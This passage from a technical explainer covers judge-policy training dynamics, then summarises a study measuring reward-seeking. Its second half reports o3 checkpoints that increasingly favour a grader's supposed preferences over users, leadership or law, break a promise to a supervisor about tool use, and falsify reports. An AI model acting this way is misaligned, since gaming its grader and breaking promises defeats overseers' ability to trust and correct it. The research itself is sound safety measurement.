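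### Which GAN lessons survive without a gradient through the judge?

All of these policies learn from scores and not from the judge's gradient. On average, a score-function update still moves the policy in the direction that raises its expected score, so the two players can still rotate. A small model of a judge that relies on length shows this. Let $x$ be an answer's length relative to the average reference, let $\theta$ be the policy's average $x$, and let the judge's raw score be $\psi x$. If the reward is the judge's probability, then near the solution and with small steps,

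$$\theta'=\tfrac14\psi,\qquad \psi'=-\tfrac12\theta-\tfrac14\left(s_{\text{ref}}^2+s_{\text{gen}}^2\right)\psi$$

where $s_{\text{ref}}$ and $s_{\text{gen}}$ are the standard deviations of length among the references and the policy's answers. Apart from the constants, this is the Dirac-GAN with a gradient penalty. The ordinary variation in length supplies the friction. A feature that hardly varies, such as a standard opening phrase, supplies almost none and is more likely to cause cycling.

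GRPO weakens this natural damping because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 produce updates of the same size as 0.01 and 0.99, so the policy doesn't slow down as the judge becomes less certain. When the judge is overconfident, scores of 0.001 and 0.003 would give a minimax generator almost no gradient, but GRPO turns them into a full-sized update, even if the difference between them is noise. Cai and colleagues leave out this division.

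Limits on the slope of the judge's score lose their most direct purpose, because no gradient passes from the score through the text to the policy. They might still reduce overfitting, as they seem to in imitation learning. Replay remains useful because it counters the judge's forgetting, and RARO's results support it directly. The judge's capacity and learning speed still affect how well its scores keep up with changes in the policy. Averaging the judge still adds delay, whichever kind of gradient the policy uses.

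Missing kinds of output are easier to restore in one respect. Suppose half the reference poems rhyme, but only 1% of the policy's do. An ideal judge scores a rhyming poem at $0.5/(0.5+0.01)\approx0.98$ and an unrhymed one at about 0.34. When the policy writes a rhyming poem, the update strongly reinforces it, whereas a pathwise gradient at an unrhymed poem might not point towards rhyme. But a group of eight samples contains a rhyming poem only about 8% of the time, and a policy that never rhymes gets no such reinforcement.

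### Does training teach a model to side with its grader?

A policy can exploit a judge without having learned that the judge exists, but a language model may learn that something grades its answers and try to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

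They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set stated that the grader preferred one coding style and that users preferred another, and the other set reversed the two. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader supposedly prefers, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

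A positive value means that the model followed the grader's preference over the users'. It matters that the two preferences conflict, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

In tests on three models, each trained to please the grader, the user or the developer, the method mostly identified whom the model was trained to please. But on three of four evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

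They then applied it to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Of the four evaluations they examined most closely, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

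Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before this fine-tuning, so the documents about honesty caused most of the difference. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

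Models trained to exploit their rewards also responded more to the grader's supposed preferences. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

These results are good evidence that siding with the grader increased during this training run. They come mostly from coding tasks (the test on falsified reports is an exception) and rely on invented beliefs that the models did not always recall. Højmark and colleagues did not test co-trained judges or compare o3 with a similar model trained without reinforcement learning. They warn that correcting a reward-seeking model may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is unknown whether retraining a judge alongside its policy would have that effect.
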